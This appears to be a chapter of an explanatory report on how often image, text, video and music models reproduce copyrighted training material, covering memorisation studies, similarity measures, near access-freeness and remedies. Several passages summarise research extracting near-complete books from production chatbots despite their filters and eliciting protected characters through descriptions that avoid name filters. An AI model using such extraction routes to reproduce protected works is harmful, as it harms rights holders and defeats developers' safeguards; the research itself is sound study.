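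Near-identical copies seem to have become rarer. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) presents a test set of 1,200 pairs of pictures that includes only about 25 clear copies, because such copies are hard to get from modern models. The pairs were chosen for the test set, so 25 in 1,200 is not a rate of copying.

### From a published rate to one designer's risk

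To estimate the chance that a designer's next generated picture infringes, someone would need to know how often people type each kind of prompt, how often the model copies in response, and how often the copy takes protected expression without permission. The experiments measure only the second, for prompts that the researchers chose. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier methods relied on help that ordinary users do not have, such as known captions, access to the training data or large-scale filtering. Somepalli and colleagues conceded that nobody had a standard sample of "typical" captions to test with.

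A hypothetical example shows how much the first factor matters. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 points towards a memorised picture, and the model then returns that picture one time in 50. Across all users, one output in 500,000 is a copy. But if a designer wants something like a famous film poster and generates 50 versions with the same model from a prompt of that kind, the chance of avoiding a copy every time is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The designer therefore has about a 64% chance of getting at least one copy.

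The third factor also changes the answer, since some copies are lawful because the original is out of copyright, the user has a licence or the matching part is unprotected. A picture can also infringe without copying any training picture, as with the film characters.

### Characters without their names

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, tested 50 popular characters, including Mario, Batman and Elsa. Given the characters' names, the open image model Playground v2.5 generated about 30 of them. It still generated 24 when each name was replaced with a description of about 60 words. For each character, the researchers had ranked 100 descriptions by how strongly the model associated them with the name. Even the lowest-ranked descriptions produced 16 characters. The words "videogame, plumber" were enough to produce Mario consistently.

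These are among the highest rates in any of the experiments, largely because of the choice of subjects. Every character was famous and every description fitted one of them, so the result does not mean that 48% of requests for a plumber infringe Nintendo's copyright. It does support the film studios' claim that subscribers can get a protected character without asking for one, and that this is not limited to a few unlucky prompts.

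The researchers used another AI model, GPT-4V, to judge whether each picture showed the character, and it was right 82.5% of the time. At that rate, it would misjudge about nine pictures in a batch of 50. A drop from 30 characters to 24 is therefore not very informative by itself, but a drop from 24 to none would be.

### Books

Copying from books is easier to count because a match in text is easier to define. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. At short intervals through each book, they took a 100-token passage and calculated the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would produce exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%.

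The 0.1% threshold is harder to reach than it sounds because the probabilities of the 50 tokens multiply. A model must give each token a probability of about 87% on average, which hardly ever happens with text it has not memorised. To check the test, the researchers ran it on a novel published after Meta had trained its Llama models. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

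On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the passages sampled from a collection of pirated books, but it had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The figure for that book depends on how often the model must reproduce a passage for it to count as memorised. About 91% of the book lies in passages the model would complete at least once in 100 tries, and 43% in passages it would complete at least half the time. In a separate run, the model wrote out nearly the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

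The models had memorised very different amounts of the plaintiffs' books in the case against Meta. Every model had memorised less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff. Judge Chhabria had understood that Llama could produce no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book, so the evidence in that case seems to have understated how much the model had memorised. The researchers also argue that these differences make class actions poorly suited to claims about memorisation, since each owner would have to prove something different. Stability could use that argument when the artists ask Judge Orrick to certify a class.

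A test for exact matches misses near copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) therefore also counts continuations that differ slightly from the original. This raised the share of Wikipedia passages counted as memorised by OLMo 2 32B, an open model, from 1.42% to 2.57%. An older Llama model had a 14% chance of producing one sentence of *The Great Gatsby* exactly, and a 36% chance of producing either the exact sentence or one of two close variants.

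Commercial chatbots have safeguards that downloaded models lack. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025 and measured how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they could obtain nearly word for word:

| Model | Share of the book |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
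| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

These were the best results, and the settings differed between models, so they can't be used to rank the companies. The team tested eleven copyrighted books, and most experiments extracted 10% or less of a book's text. All four models are now out of date. The Claude result still matters legally because Judge Alsup had relied on Anthropic's filters keeping copied passages from users.

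*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser measure, the share of a book that matches the model's output in runs of five words or more. Before fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), GPT-4o reproduced 7.36% of a book on average, with no run longer than 26 words. Fine-tuning raised the share to as much as 85–90% for some books.

In one set of tests, fine-tuned models reproduced an average of 48.5% of a book, but about three-quarters of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words. Only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more, or roughly 2.7% of the book. A court would care far more about those long passages than about hundreds of scattered phrases. Some books had many long passages, and runs of 50 words or more covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

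### Video and music

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, prompted four open text-to-video models with the captions of the 500 most duplicated clips in a training set. They compared every frame of each generated video with every frame of the training clips, and counted the video as a copy if its highest similarity score passed 0.4. On this measure, the models copied in 3.8% to 20.2% of attempts. Those figures are closer to a worst case than an average, because the study chose captions for duplication and counted a whole video as a copy if any one of its many frames matched.

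By contrast, *VMDT* (2025), a set of safety tests for video models, found no sign that open or commercial models had memorised training clips verbatim. Both results can be true, since a test that finds little resemblance overall may still miss the few clips that appeared hundreds of times in a model's training data. Neither study counted how often models reproduced characters, which are the studios' main concern.

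Developers have published even less about music. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), few of them measure memorisation at all. One exception is *YuE* (2025), the paper on an open model that writes whole songs. The paper compares the melodies of 1,200 training samples with those of 1,200 generated ones. Even the most similar pairs were much less alike than an original song and a cover of it, and it concludes that the model does not memorise whole songs.

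The test could easily have missed a few copies. Comparing every sample in one set with every sample in the other gives 1.44 million pairs, and the analysis covered the top 1%, or 14,400. Twelve copied melodies would be less than 0.1% of those and would barely change the overall pattern. A test of melody also does not cover lyrics or recorded sound, and the record labels suing Suno complain about recordings.

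A newer audit, *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), checked a music generator for both copied recordings and copied compositions. The generator keeps a record of the tracks it draws on, and the auditors searched for generated parts that reproduced a training track missing from that record. They found one when they reused the exact inputs from training, and none when they used inputs from tracks outside the training data. The result is encouraging for that system, but popular song generators do not work from such a record. The developers of another open model, ACE-Step, warn users of "unintentional copyright infringement", according to *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026).

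### How a similarity score differs from a legal test

All these counts depend on a score and a cut-off. There are several kinds of score, and each differs from the legal tests in its own way.

| Measure | How it works | How it departs from the law |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | Averages the difference between matching points in two pictures | Ignores whether the shared part is protected. A mirror image of a painting can score as a different picture. |
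| Copy-detection embedding | A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, which stay close together if someone crops or recolours the picture | Flags a shared background that anyone may use, and can miss a character in a new pose |
| CLIP embedding | Does the same with a network that learned to match pictures with captions | Rewards a shared subject, which is often only a shared idea |
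| Matching text | Counts runs of identical words | Counts a Bible verse, but misses a novel's plot in fresh words |
| Model judge | An AI model compares the works and gives a score or a verdict | Applies one standard to works that have very different degrees of protection |

Pixel distance is the simplest measure to work through. It is the square root of the average squared difference between two pictures' colour values, which run from 0 to 1. If two photographers independently photograph a clear blue sky and every value differs by 0.04, the distance is 0.04, so a strict cut-off of 0.05 labels one photograph a copy of the other. The second photographer has not infringed, because nobody copied anything and a plain sky leaves almost nothing for copyright to protect. Nasr and colleagues had this problem with a set of small pictures, where nearly all the "copies" found at 0.05 were skies and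 green landscapes.

The generated picture of Yoda washing dishes matches no film frame, because no film shows him at a sink. If half the values differ from the nearest frame by 0.5 and the rest agree, the distance is 0.35, far above the 0.15 limit that Nasr and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion. The software would classify the picture as new, but it is recognizably Yoda, and Disney would have a strong claim. Similarly, the researchers did not count a generated portrait that was plainly Barack Obama, because its distance from every training picture was above 0.3.

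They excluded the blue skies by counting a picture as a match only if it was unusually close to one training picture compared with its 50 nearest neighbours. A sky is close to hundreds of others, so it no longer counts. This works a little like filtering out stock elements, but it treats anything common as free to copy. A famous poster that appears 500 times in the training data also has many close neighbours, so the adjustment could discount it too, even though popularity doesn't reduce its owner's rights.

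Some researchers have tried to base their scores on the legal test. *On Copyright Risks of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) treats part of a picture as substantially similar if its CLIP score against a protected picture is above 0.85. The greeting-card company's fox, which shared only a red coat and a street lamp with the illustrator's painting, could score above 0.85 and still be lawful. *CopyJudge* (2025) uses a more sophisticated method, in which several AI models that can interpret pictures go through abstraction, filtration and comparison, as in the *Altai* software case, and debate the result. If the final score passes a threshold, the system reports infringement.

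That follows the extrinsic test fairly closely. But one threshold cannot suit both a weather app, whose layout is infringed only by a virtually identical screen, and Darth Vader, who has broad protection in any pose. The score also doesn't account for licences or fair use. In the Ninth Circuit, a jury currently makes the final decision on similarity, and it may find none between a photograph and a tattoo that an artist traced from it. It is more realistic to use a tool like this to help a design team choose which of 200 drafts to show a lawyer than to decide cases.

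None of these studies counted copied app screens or web pages. Their measures would work poorly on them, since two independently designed weather apps share many elements that nobody owns. A test for copying from training data would probably also have missed Figma's weather app, which apparently came from example screens in the company's own kit.

### Near access-freeness

Instead of searching for copies afterwards, a developer could try to guarantee in advance that they will be rare. Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed such a guarantee in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). For each copyrighted work *C*, they imagine a "safe" model that trained without any access to it. The real model is *k*-near access-free for a prompt *x* if its behaviour stays close to that of the safe model, whichever work one chooses. In the strictest version, this must hold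 for every possible output *y*:

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

The left side is the real model's probability of producing the output. When *k* is 0, the real model can be no more likely to produce it than a model that never saw the work, but when *k* is 10, it can be up to 1,024 times as likely.

The guarantee still strongly protects long passages. If the safe model gives each token in a 50-token passage a one-in-eight chance, its chance of writing the whole passage is 1 in 2^150. Even with *k* at 50, the real model's chance is at most 1 in 2^100, which is effectively zero. For a five-token slogan with the same odds per token, the safe model's chance is 1 in 2^15. Multiplying that by 2^50 gives a limit far above 100%, so the guarantee doesn't restrict how often the real model can reproduce the slogan.

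A developer can build such a model by splitting the training data into two halves, with each work in only one, and training a separate model on each half. For every possible output, the combined system takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here is how that might work for the illustrator's fox, treating all other foxes as a single result.

| | A copy of the painting | Some other fox |
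|---|---|---|
| Model A, which trained on the painting | 40% | 60% |
| Model B, which did not | About 0% | About 100% |
| The lower of the two | About 0% | 60% |
| After scaling | About 0% | About 100% |

Scaling multiplied the lower figures by 100/60, or about 1.67, so the combined system is at most 1.67 times as likely as Model B to produce any given output. That makes *k* about 0.74.

The construction fails if both halves contain copies of the painting, because both models may then memorise it. A developer can remove duplicates of one picture, though not perfectly. But Minions appear on toys, posters and lunch boxes in thousands of different photographs, so it would be very hard to keep them out of one half of the data.

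*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) raises a different objection, proving that a model can meet the definition and still enable verbatim copying. The guarantee covers only a single prompt that does not depend on the training data. It does not cover a series of prompts, since each answer may reveal a little of the work, or a prompt built from the work's unprotected ideas, which is how many people would ask for something like a book they admire.

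More fundamentally, no such limit can stand in for copyright law. Vyas, Kakade and Barak meant their definition to reflect both access and substantial similarity, but it mainly measures how much access changed the output, which is the question of copying in fact. It does not distinguish a novelist's sentences from a telephone number, so a model could fail the test by learning facts that anyone may use. It also ignores licences, quotation in a review and pictures that users upload themselves. A low *k* could still be useful evidence for a developer, much as clean-room records are for a software company, provided the court accepts that the safe model had no access to the work.

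### Measured effects of the remedies

Removing duplicates from training data reduces copying but does not eliminate it. Nasr and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 small pictures and found copies of 1,280 of them in its output. When they removed 5,275 near-duplicates and trained again, the number fell to 986, a reduction of 23%. They expected a larger effect on bigger models, where copying depended more heavily on duplication. *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (2024) reports that Stable Diffusion 2.1 still reproduces training pictures, although its developers had removed duplicates. Simple pictures and very specific prompts remain a problem. Webster found that template copies also survive, perhaps because software that looks for whole duplicates does not flag 50 different product photographs that show the same sofa.

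Filters on prompts and outputs can have a larger effect, at least on the material they target. With no safeguard, Playground v2.5 drew about 30 of the 50 characters in the test by He and colleagues. When software rewrote the prompt in more general terms, the number fell to 14. Adding a list of things for the model to avoid, including the character's name and typical features, reduced it to about four, 86% below the original figure. The pictures still matched the request about as well. However, the researchers assumed that the system had already identified the character to avoid, which is harder when the user types "videogame, plumber" than when the user types "Mario". The judge's error rate also makes it hard to tell four characters from none. GitHub says that about 1% of Copilot's suggestions match public code, so Copilot's optional filter has much less to remove.

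Leaving works out of the training data should be the most reliable remedy. The closest thing to a test of this is Cooper and colleagues' work on books. They tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and it could complete only four short passages. The model had not memorised the book itself, but it had memorised these passages because they were quotations that appear all over the web, such as verses from the King James Bible and a line from an Obama speech.

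A model can memorise a licensed picture as easily as any other. The developer has permission to train on the picture, but whether a customer may publish a near copy depends on the licence. A licensed library may also include a contributor's drawing of somebody else's character. None of these experiments tested an image generator trained only on licensed pictures, so they don't show how much safer one would be.
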